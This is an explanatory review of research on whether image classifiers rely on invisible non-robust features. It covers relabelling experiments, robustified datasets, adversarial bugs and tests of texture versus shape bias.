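# Whether neural networks learn every statistical pattern in their data, and how adversarial training changes what they learn

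## What it means to use every pattern in the data

An image classifier is a program that takes in the numbers that make up a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. An engineer starts with random weights and runs labelled pictures through the network. For each picture, a formula computes the loss, which is high when the network assigns the correct label a low probability. Software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Standard training applies this procedure to unmodified pictures and doesn't otherwise restrict what information the network uses to reach its answers.

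A low loss therefore doesn't show which patterns the network used. A person tells cats from dogs by their ears, muzzle and build. But a photograph also has a texture, a background, traces of the camera, and faint regularities spread over thousands of pixels, and some of these may predict the label as reliably as ears do. When a network relies on a pattern its makers did not intend, this is usually called *shortcut learning*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a toy example in which a network was meant to classify objects by shape but learned to classify them by their location in the image. On test images where location no longer predicted the category, its accuracy fell to chance. Both rules fit the training images, so the network could not have learned from them which rule was intended.

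### Features and usefulness

"Pattern" is a loose word, and the usual way to tighten it comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that takes an input x and returns a number. How furry a picture looks is a feature. So is the sum of three thousand pixel values, each multiplied by some tiny coefficient that means nothing to anyone. To make features comparable, they shift and scale each one to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, write the label y as +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature is then ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than zero, if

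E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the whole data distribution, meaning all the pictures the source could produce and not just those in the training set. The product y·f(x) is positive whenever the feature points to the right class. Take a feature that returns +1 for pointed ears and −1 otherwise, and suppose it agrees with the label on 95% of pictures. Its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. One that agrees only 55% of the time scores 0.10, which still counts.

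In the same framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and predicts the label from the sign of the total. The simplest loss the paper considers is the negative of the average of y times that total. Each feature therefore contributes −w·E[y·f(x)] to the loss, where E[y·f(x)] is the feature's usefulness, and none of its other properties matter. If "ears" and an invisible pixel pattern both have a usefulness of 0.3, putting the same weight on either lowers the loss by the same amount. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already noted that under standard training even a feature slightly correlated with the label helps, because a classifier can combine many weak features into one that is nearly always right.

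### Adversarial examples and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network mislabel it. They found changes that people can hardly see, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples. Many of these also fooled networks that had a different design or were trained on a separate half of the data, so a quirk of one training run was an unlikely explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the effect arises because a network sums thousands of pixel values, so tiny shifts that all push the sum in the same direction add up to a large change in the output.

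To call a change small, we need a way to measure it. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. A change to it, written δ, is another list of 3,072 numbers. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker's change may have. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a leaderboard for comparing networks, which fixes ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet, a much larger collection in a thousand classes. These are still the usual values, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses them to compare 186 networks.

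The budget is a fraction of 255 because computers normally store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. A pixel with red at 120, green at 64 and blue at 200 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green and 192 to 208 in blue, which is a slightly different shade of the same colour. Every other pixel can change just as much at the same time, each in its own direction.

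With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, by contrast, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by a little over two steps each, or change a single value by half the range. An ℓ∞ change of the full eight steps in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times this budget.

The people who run the benchmark use conventional budgets, chosen so that the true label should stay the same, rather than measurements of human eyesight. Goodfellow and colleagues used a stricter standard, reasoning that because an 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, a sensible classifier should not respond to changes smaller than that. A budget of 8/255 is eight times that size. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because even simple detection programs catch nearly all the altered pictures. This objection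 matters more for defending a system against real attackers than for studying what a network relies on, where the altered pictures don't need to escape detection. Croce and colleagues themselves call resistance to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. Fog over a street scene, for example, changes an image by far more than any of these budgets allows.

### Robust and non-robust features

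With a budget in hand, the second definition of Ilyas and colleagues is a small step from the first. Let Δ(x) be the set of changes an attacker may make to the picture x. A useful feature is robust if, for some γ greater than zero,

E[inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

The "inf" is the lowest value that any allowed change can produce. So the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture separately, and the feature must still point to the right class on average. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails this one for every γ ≥ 0, so its average under attack is negative and it points to the wrong class on average.

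*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) considers features that are weighted sums of pixel values. The robust usefulness of such a feature is its usefulness minus ε times its fragility, where ε is the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, fragility is the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, divided by how much the weighted sum typically varies from picture to picture. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the budget. For example, a feature with usefulness 0.5 and fragility 20 is robust at a budget of 4/255, where its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19. At 8/255 its robust usefulness is 0.5 − 0.63 = −0.13, so it is non-robust.

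The definition is too broad, as Goh also points out. A mixture of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one, in the right proportion, counts as useful and non-robust, although all its predictive power comes from the robust feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset trivially has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that the formal framework is loose and rely on experiments instead. Networks trained on deliberately relabelled pictures could still classify ordinary ones, which would have been impossible if the fragile features were only Goh's mixtures. This seems the right approach, because the definition describes what to look for and experiments have to show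 that it exists.

A feature that is useful on average over the whole distribution can still do harm on a particular picture, even with no attacker involved. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same network on the 50,000 unmodified validation pictures of ImageNet. One had standard training and the other had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to raise the network's error. The adversarially trained network was right and the standard one wrong on 2,140 pictures, or 4.3%, while the reverse held for 5,002. Filtering out the finest detail let the standard network classify up to 31.8% of the 2,140 pictures correctly. Any two networks disagree about some pictures, so misleading fine patterns probably account for only part of the 4.3%.

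### Two things called noise

People call a pattern noise when it looks like static, and also when it predicts nothing. These two properties are unrelated, and a lot of confusion about what networks learn comes from treating them as the same.

A noise-like signal looks like static to a person but predicts the label on new data. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in medical pictures in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On PathMNIST, a set of small tissue images in nine classes, they trained a network on data in which only the non-robust features matched the labels, so the images would have looked mislabelled to a pathologist. The network still scored 59.24% on ordinary test images, compared with 11% for guessing.

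Sample noise is the opposite case. It consists of wrong labels and coincidences that hold only in one training set. For example, if a thousand random pixel patterns unrelated to cats are compared with the labels of a hundred pictures, half of them cats, the best pattern will typically have a correlation of about 0.3 with the labels. On the next hundred pictures, that correlation will drop to around zero. The pattern was never a useful feature by the definition above, which averages over the distribution. But a training procedure can average only over the sample, where the coincidence looks the same as a real feature of strength 0.3, and it takes fresh data to tell them apart.

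Tiny changes to an input can fool a network even when the data contain no hidden signal, so this fragility alone does not show that a network was using one. Nakkiran built a simple task, telling all-white images from all-black ones, then added slight random variation to the pixels and gave a tenth of the images the wrong label. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule solves the task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust when training stopped after one pass through the data. Its fragility came from memorising the wrong labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that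 do not work through non-robust features.

### Three versions of the claim

People remember the 2019 claim that classifiers "tend to use any available signal" to raise their accuracy. It is easy to overinterpret. People make at least three different claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest is that networks use some patterns people cannot see. One sound demonstration on one dataset is enough to establish it.

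A stronger claim is that networks use every pattern that would lower the loss, so a single such pattern left unused would be a counterexample. The framework of Ilyas and colleagues asserts something like this, but only for useful features in F, the set of features the classifier is made of. How a feature gets into F is a separate question. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues write that the presence of such features in the data "doesn't mean that any model will learn to pick up these features", and that some may be learnable only by certain network designs. The choice of loss is another reason to doubt the claim. The simple loss above keeps rewarding additional features at the same rate, but the losses engineers actually use level off once the network is confident and correct, so a feature that mostly repeats what the network already has lowers them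 very little.

The strongest claim is that networks use every pattern in their training data, including every coincidence and wrong label. The 2019 paper argued nearly the opposite, that the invisible patterns carry over to new pictures and so cannot be accidents of one finite sample. In Nakkiran's experiment with black and white images, the network showed no sign of having learned the wrong labels after the first pass through the data, but it had learned them by the end of training. This suggests that whether the claim holds may depend on how long training has run, even for the same network and dataset.

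Anyone deploying a network first has to find out which patterns it relies on, because this can't be inferred from any of the three claims. The next step is to estimate how much accuracy would be lost by removing a pattern. The loss can be large. Bunzel puts the average drop in accuracy on unmodified images at 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, relative to standard networks of the same or a closely related design. The loss can also be worth accepting. On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 points on clean images but raised it by 21 points on images with blur, altered contrast and similar damage. Training makes sense only after these two steps, and the result should then be checked with strong attacks, since a weak or badly tuned attack will make almost any network look robust.

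## Testing whether a network relies on patterns people cannot see

People cannot see these patterns, so it is hard to delete one from a photograph and check whether a network's accuracy falls. Ilyas and colleagues instead used a trained network to find the patterns. They altered each picture just enough to change the network's answer, relabelled it with that wrong answer, and tested whether a second network trained on these pictures could recognise objects in ordinary ones.

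### The relabelling test

These are the steps, with the settings for CIFAR-10:

1. Train a classifier in the standard way on the ordinary training pictures.
2. Pick a target class for each training picture. Either draw it at random from the ten classes, or shift every label to the next class on the list, so that birds become cats, cats become deer and so on.
3. Change the picture slightly so that the classifier assigns it to the target class. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that lower the classifier's loss for the target class, and pulls the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
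4. Save the altered picture with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network from random weights on the saved pictures only, then test it on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, every label in the new training set looks wrong if the labels were shifted, and about nine in ten look wrong if they were chosen at random. If the small changes exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second network would learn those quirks, which would not help it classify ordinary pictures.

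The second network scored well above the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. It scored 63.3% when trained with random target labels and 43.7% with shifted labels, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data. The scores were higher on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that sorts animals into nine broad groups: 96.6% with the original data, 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels. Researchers have used the CIFAR-10 test pictures so often that some methods may fit them by accident, so Ilyas and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar pictures. The scores there were 55% with random labels and 44% with shifted labels.

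Anyone who repeats the test has to decide when to stop training the second network. Held-out pictures from the relabelled set also have wrong labels, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the network does on real pictures. Choosing the stopping point with correctly labelled pictures would bring correct labels into training, which the test is meant to avoid. Ilyas and colleagues therefore report the accuracy at the end of training, even where it was higher earlier.

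The result has held up in replications, although the scores vary a good deal. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of the invited critics, both initially sceptical, independently rebuilt the experiment, and that no attempt to replicate it failed. Later, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported scores of 46.8% with random labels and 21.9% with shifted labels, while *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reported 62.0% and 33.4%.

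### Why shifted labels make the stricter test

The shifted version has the lower score but is better evidence. For example, its training pictures of cats are labeled "deer", and the pictures labeled "cat" are birds to which PGD has added a faint cat pattern. A network can therefore learn that a visible cat shape means "deer" and that a faint cat pattern means "cat". An ordinary test picture of a cat contains both, and only the second rule labels it correctly. A network that used only visible shapes would score close to zero, well below guessing, so visible shapes can't explain a score of 43.7%.

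Random labels are less reliable than swapped labels for this test, because the attack can create a correlation between the visible shapes and the labels where there was none. Engstrom and colleagues, the same six researchers as Ilyas and colleagues, explain this in a reply to their critics, using a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose the attack can move it by 0.1. Among pictures with the random label "cat", half are cats, which move up to 1.1, and half are dogs, which move up to −0.9. The average is now 0.1 instead of zero, and a network can learn from this small correlation in the correct direction even though the feature is robust. If the labels are swapped instead, every picture labeled "cat" is a dog at −0.9, so the feature still strongly indicates the opposite label.

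This leak is large enough to matter. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) took the ten features of a robust linear model, whose resistance to attack can be calculated exactly, and trained a classifier on the relabelled pictures using only those features. With random labels, the classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test pictures. With shifted labels it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leak there. The 23.5% is a lower bound, because a deep network could extract more from the visible content than a linear one. Goh compares this score with a total of 88%, but that matches the score for Restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so visible features could explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above guessing, or about a quarter.

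Engstrom and colleagues agreed the concern was valid and said it was one of the main reasons they built the shifted set. The concern applies equally to later work that used only random labels, including the medical-image tests by Mouton and colleagues.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which they made the small changes with an adversarially trained network instead of a standard one. Changes this small usually fail to alter such a network's answer, so the altered pictures contain little of the target class. The second network scored 25.2% with random labels, close to Goh's figure for the leak, and 5.8% with shifted ones. When the shifted-label network was marked against the shifted labels, so that "deer" counted as correct for a cat, it scored 65.5%, because it had learned the visible shapes under the wrong names. The network trained on the original shifted set scored only 16.2%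 when marked this way.

Engstrom and colleagues conclude from the comparison of 43.7% with 16.2% that networks can rely more on fragile features than on robust ones, but this depends on the set-up. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted test with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the second network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible shapes. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. The results support little more than the conclusion that the network learned both rules to some extent in every version.

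### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran's main objection was that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern at all. To make them, he trained ten more networks of the same design as the one under attack, each from different random weights. He then searched for changes that would fool the first network while the other ten still gave the right answer. In symbols, each PGD step lowers

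L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where L is the loss, f is the network under attack, the fᵢ are the ten others, x′ is the altered picture, t is the target class and y is the true class. The first term pushes the picture towards the target class for f alone. The second removes anything that the other networks would also take as evidence for that class.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these attacks succeeded on the first network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary PGD. But they rarely transferred to other networks. A freshly trained network gave the target answer for 0.8% of them, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran used them in the shifted version of the relabelling test, the new network learned the visible shapes with the wrong names and almost nothing else, scoring 75.9% on the shifted labels and 2.5% on the true ones. With ordinary PGD, it scored 23.7%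 on the true labels.

So at the same budget, one network can be sensitive to directions that mean nothing for real pictures and also rely on directions that help it classify them. The choice of attack determines which weakness appears. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, and wrote that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claimed that some do, and so repairing a network's errors would not be enough to make it robust. The relabelling test can separate the two weaknesses because, if the first were the only one, nothing learned from the altered pictures would carry over to real ones.

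The non-transferring attacks also support part of the original argument. If fragile features belong to the data, different networks should learn similar ones, and an attack on one network should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the same shifted set, which they made with a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Nakkiran's set fits the same trend, since the attacks used to make it barely transferred and networks learned almost nothing from it.

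Nakkiran also drew a practical warning from the original result. Because the labels are symmetric, someone who could invisibly alter every training picture, leaving all the labels correct, could make the trained network give shifted answers. Going by the 43.7% score, it would call cats birds and dogs deer about 43.7% of the time. Checking the training labels by eye would not reveal the problem.

### Is it only copying the first network?

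Perhaps the pictures don't need to be changed, and the first network's labels are enough to teach the second network what the first one learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, tested this with unaltered pictures. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching 63.1% on the test set. He then used it to label all 50,000 training pictures and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these pictures with the first network's wrong labels scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

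In a second experiment, Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits and used it to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might get the label "8". A new network trained only on these labelled pictures then read real digits with 91.04% accuracy. Wallace concluded that the relabelling test is a special case of distillation, which means training one network on the outputs of another. On this view, a trained network's wrong answers still contain a lot of information about what it has learned.

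Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was close to their own explanation. Their result holds when the second network has a different design from the first, so the second can't be copying weights. It must be learning features from the first, and those features must work on real pictures for it to score well on them. For example, a half-trained network may have learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, and so call a horse in a field a frog. A second network that learns to link green with frogs from this mistake will get some real frogs right. They also pointed to Nakkiran's attacks, which produce altered pictures that match the first network's answers as well as those from ordinary PGD. A new network learns almost nothing useful from Nakkiran's pictures, so agreement with a trained network is not enough by itself to teach useful features.

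Wallace's result is still a good reason to be careful when interpreting the relabelling test, which measures features that the first network learned and can pass on. But his experiments provide little evidence about invisible patterns, because people can see the horse's green field. In the relabelling test, the target class is fixed before the attack starts, so any correct link between the picture and its new label must come from the small change.

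### A training set without the fragile features

If fragile features in the data make networks fragile, ordinary training on data without those features should produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with what they call a robustified dataset.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used an adversarially trained network to build a new training set. The network computes its final answer from the list of numbers in its penultimate layer, and these numbers are the features it uses. For each training picture x, the method took another training picture at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until the penultimate layer gave nearly the same numbers for it as for x. The adjusted picture was saved with the label of x. Because the starting picture was chosen at random, any pattern left over from it has no connection with the label, so the only useful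 features in the new set should be ones that a robust network uses.

They then trained a new network on these pictures in the standard way, without attacks. As a control, they repeated the construction using a standard network's penultimate layer. The results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures, with ℓ2 attacks, were as follows.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
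|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified pictures | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control pictures | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified pictures produced a network that resisted nearly half of the weaker attacks, while the same training on the control pictures produced one with almost no resistance. The control pictures look mostly like the random pictures they started from, so their labels seem wrong to a person, but the network trained on them had higher clean accuracy. Fragility therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method or the network's design.

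But the robustified network is still much weaker than the adversarially trained one it came from. Part of the gap comes from the difference between robustified and real pictures. In a version that started from random noise, the new network's robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.33% on its own training pictures, 62.49% on unseen robustified pictures and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures. The method also requires a robust network to begin with, so it doesn't remove the need to train one.

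Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, retested the robustness with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks. Their network had a robust accuracy of 18.93% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure. Robust accuracy also depended heavily on routine choices. In a similar run, removing the usual random flips and crops of the training pictures lowered it from 19.49% to 8.24%, while clean accuracy fell by only four points.

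### Networks that learn without labels

All these experiments used supervised training, in which a network learns from labelled examples. Li and colleagues asked whether fragile features also help networks that learn from pictures alone. They tried three methods. Contrastive learning teaches a network to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of one picture. Masked-image modelling hides patches of a picture and trains the network to fill them in. Diffusion models learn to remove random noise added to pictures. After training each network on a set of pictures, the researchers kept its internal descriptions unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier on them.

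Li and colleagues compared robustified pictures with pictures built from a standard network's features, like the control pictures above. For supervised training and each of the three label-free methods, they divided the accuracy reached with these pictures by the accuracy reached with natural ones, then took the lowest ratio. On CIFAR-10 the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different designs of supervised network, but poorly between networks that had learned by different methods. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning, and are not "real" features.

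Whether this refutes the 2019 claim depends on what "useful" means. Li and colleagues count a feature as useful only if it helps under every method of learning, which is a much stricter requirement than correlation with the correct label. Their set-up also makes a low score likely even for a pattern that predicts the label well. Each constructed picture mostly shows the random picture it was made from, with a faint pattern on top that matches the label. A network trained to fill in missing patches without seeing any labels is likely to represent the visible scene and discard the faint pattern, so the linear classifier receives a description of the wrong object.

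Further tests in the same paper support the narrower reading. Li and colleagues built fragile patterns from the label-free networks themselves, and these worked best with the method that produced them. Patterns from a contrastive network gave 60.02% when a new contrastive network learned from them, but only 18.71% under supervised training. For diffusion models the figures were 31.08% and 14.07%. The masked-image patterns were weak with every method, giving 22.19% with their own and 21.65% with contrastive learning. Training without labels can therefore also produce fragile, useful patterns, but different methods pick up different ones.

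That limits the original claim without refuting it. A supervised classifier can still rely on patterns that predict labels and that other learning methods mostly ignore. But the finding is evidence against the idea that any network trained on the same pictures would learn the same hidden patterns. Someone who builds a classifier on top of a network trained without labels can't assume the supervised result applies, and would need to run the test on that network.

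### Telling the two kinds of adversarial example apart

After Nakkiran's work, it was clear that some adversarial examples use features of the data and others are errors specific to one network. Researchers still could not tell how many of each kind an ordinary attack produces. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes measuring this by how other networks respond to the altered picture.

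The researchers trained four copies of the attacked network, with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They averaged the copies' output probabilities for the original picture, did the same for the altered one, and computed the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They then divided this distance by the typical distance between two ordinary pictures from the relevant classes. A score near 1 means that the copies' answers changed as much as they would between, say, a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means that their answers barely changed, so the attack exploited an adversarial bug, an error specific to the attacked network.

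This test works only if copies of a network learn similar features. That is plausible for standard image classifiers but may not hold where results vary a lot between training runs. The researchers also expect a continuous range between the two types, so any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary.

Two checks support the measure. In the first, new networks trained on relabelled sets built with Nakkiran's non-transferring attacks scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, so examples with low scores on the measure teach a new network almost nothing. The second check applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to the altered pictures. Ordinary PGD examples still got the target label 95.1% of the time, but only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples did, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

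The table below shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored under 0.10, and so were probably bugs, for networks trained in three ways.

| Attack size (ℓ∞) | Standard training | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
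| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

For the standard network, most successful attacks at the smallest size are bugs, and at the usual budget of 8/255 hardly any are. A bug often needs only a tiny change, while adding enough of another class's pattern takes a larger one, and PGD tends to add the pattern when the budget is large enough. The same shift happens in the adversarially trained network, but at much larger sizes. These are shares of successful attacks, and far fewer attacks succeed against the adversarially trained network. Its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 61.6%, compared with 0.7% for the standard network.

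The middle column shows results for sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that was not designed to defend against adversarial examples. It looks for weights at which the loss stays low even after the worst small change to the weights, while adversarial training does the same for changes to the picture. Networks trained with the sharpness-aware method resist very small attacks somewhat better, and the new measure provides evidence against an earlier explanation that the method encourages robust features. At 1/255, robust accuracy rose from 66.5% to 79.1% and the share of bugs fell by more than half. But the average ℓ2 change needed to alter the features was 0.38 for both the standard and the sharpness-aware networks, compared with 1.61 for the adversarially trained one. The method therefore removes many bugs but leaves the features as fragile as before, which explains why it gives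 almost no protection at 5/255 and above.

The researchers think bugs are connected with sharpness because the loss has a narrow dip around a bug, so a small random change to the pixels is often enough to restore the correct answer. Around an ordinary picture, or an adversarial example that uses real features, the loss changes gradually as the pixels change.

### Why robustified data falls short

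The same researchers repeated the robustified-data experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found a much wider gap between the adversarially trained network and a network trained in the standard way on robustified pictures. With attacks of size 8/255, the adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of 61.6%. The other network had 2.0%, despite its clean accuracy of 84.5%. The gap was smaller for weaker attacks, with robust accuracies of 83.2% and 42.2% at 3/255.

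Li and colleagues had taken such gaps as evidence that robust features are not enough, because a network can have weaknesses that don't come from the data. If that were the full explanation, most successful attacks on the robustified network should be bugs, but at 8/255 only 9.6% of them scored under 0.10. Most worked by changing features that the copies also used, so the network had gone back to fragile features even though its training pictures were supposed to contain none.

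To check this, the researchers built a second robustified set from the features of the network trained on the first one. The new pictures looked mostly like their random starting pictures, just as pictures built from a standard network do. It seems a training set can't determine how a network computes its features. A picture that shows a dog's head clearly enough for a robust network also contains the fine detail of the nose and fur, and standard training can use that detail.

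Springer and colleagues had already found evidence that the two kinds of feature are mixed up in this way. They trained networks on relabelled pictures in which only fragile features were useful, then tested them on robustified pictures in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with random labels scored between 21% and 24% on pictures built from robust networks. Those trained with shifted labels scored between 11% and 14%. That is barely above guessing, but the visible features in their training pictures indicated the wrong class, which should have pushed their scores below guessing. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the networks trained with shifted labels scored 22% to 24%, where guessing gives 11%. Springer and colleagues infer that many fragile features respond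 to small parts of things people see, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to separate accidents of the dataset.

### Reading a positive result

Suppose someone runs the shifted version on their own classifier, and the second network scores well above both guessing and a control with non-transferring attacks. They can conclude that changes too small for a person to notice alter the classifier's answers through patterns that also predict the correct label on new pictures. The classifier therefore uses some patterns people cannot see. The result doesn't show that it uses every pattern, because the attack finds only patterns the classifier has already learned.

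Measuring how much a pattern contributes to a classifier's accuracy requires training a network without it. The score doesn't measure this, because much of what the fragile features reveal about a picture is also available from its visible content. On CIFAR-10, fragile features alone gave 43.7% accuracy in the strict test, yet the adversarially trained network, which has to avoid relying on them within its budget, was only 4.4 points less accurate on clean pictures than the standard one.

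A good score also doesn't show what the patterns are. They might be traces of the camera, or whiskers, or they might not be single patterns at all. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks store more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. An attack can then slightly change many unrelated features, and the interference adds up to a large change in the feature it targets. On this account, the second network learns from the altered pictures because they contain jumbled pieces of many useful features. Gorton and Lewis support the general idea with experiments on small artificial networks, but they offer it only as a possible explanation for the relabelling result.

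A poor score is harder to interpret than a good one. Nakkiran got scores of 23.7% and 2.5% with the same kind of network, pictures and budget by changing only the attack. Someone who had run only the second attack might have concluded that the network used no hidden patterns.

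## Testing reliance on texture, shape, colour and fine detail

The relabelling test shows that a classifier uses some patterns people cannot see, but not how much these patterns matter compared with cues people can name. Researchers can test reliance on texture, shape, colour and fine detail more directly by making two cues point to different classes, removing one cue from the picture, or filtering out detail at a particular scale.

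### Conflicting cues

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) asked whether networks recognise a cat by its outline or by its fur. They first removed the texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on both. But the networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style might explain the errors. The researchers therefore made pictures that kept natural-looking surface detail and each contained evidence for two classes.

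The study started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes, and 48 texture pictures, three for each class. A texture picture might show a patch of elephant skin or, for manufactured objects, many bottles side by side. The study kept only pictures that all four of its networks classified correctly. A style-transfer program, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, combined them into 1,280 new pictures, such as a cat with elephant skin. The analysis left out 80 of these because their shape and texture came from the same class.

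Ten people saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks' answers were sorted into the same 16 classes. The score, called shape bias, ignores every answer that matches neither cue:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

Here N_shape is the number of pictures for which the answer matched the shape, and N_texture is the number for which it matched the texture. People scored 95.9%, while AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. All four networks are convolutional networks (CNNs), which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in a picture. After this result, "texture bias" became the common description of how CNNs classify pictures. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the bias more to the training data than to the networks' design, because ResNet-50 scored 81% when trained on repainted pictures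 whose texture no longer matched the label.

Two control experiments complicate the result. In one, a new group of people still showed a substantial shape bias when told to ignore the shape and click on the texture. In the other, the researchers cut texture pictures to the outline of an object on a white background, and the networks showed a weaker texture bias on these pictures.

### Objections to the conflict test

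Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, make three criticisms of the procedure:

- The texture cue is not pure. A boat repainted with a "chair texture" contains colours and recognisable pieces of chairs, so a network that answers "chair" may be responding to small shapes.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A CNN adds up evidence from all positions, so the texture class has an advantage that has nothing to do with preference.
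- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have pushed them towards shape when they were unsure.

In the control with white backgrounds, the texture covered only the object and the texture bias shrank, which fits the point about spreading. But those pictures differed from the others in several ways, and Geirhos and colleagues found them harder to interpret.

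Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that people and networks often cannot recognise either cue. Geirhos and colleagues had noted in 2018 that many of the conflict pictures seemed hard for both. Kim and colleagues measured agreement among people on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and found 0.73 for the shapes in these pictures but only 0.29 for the textures.

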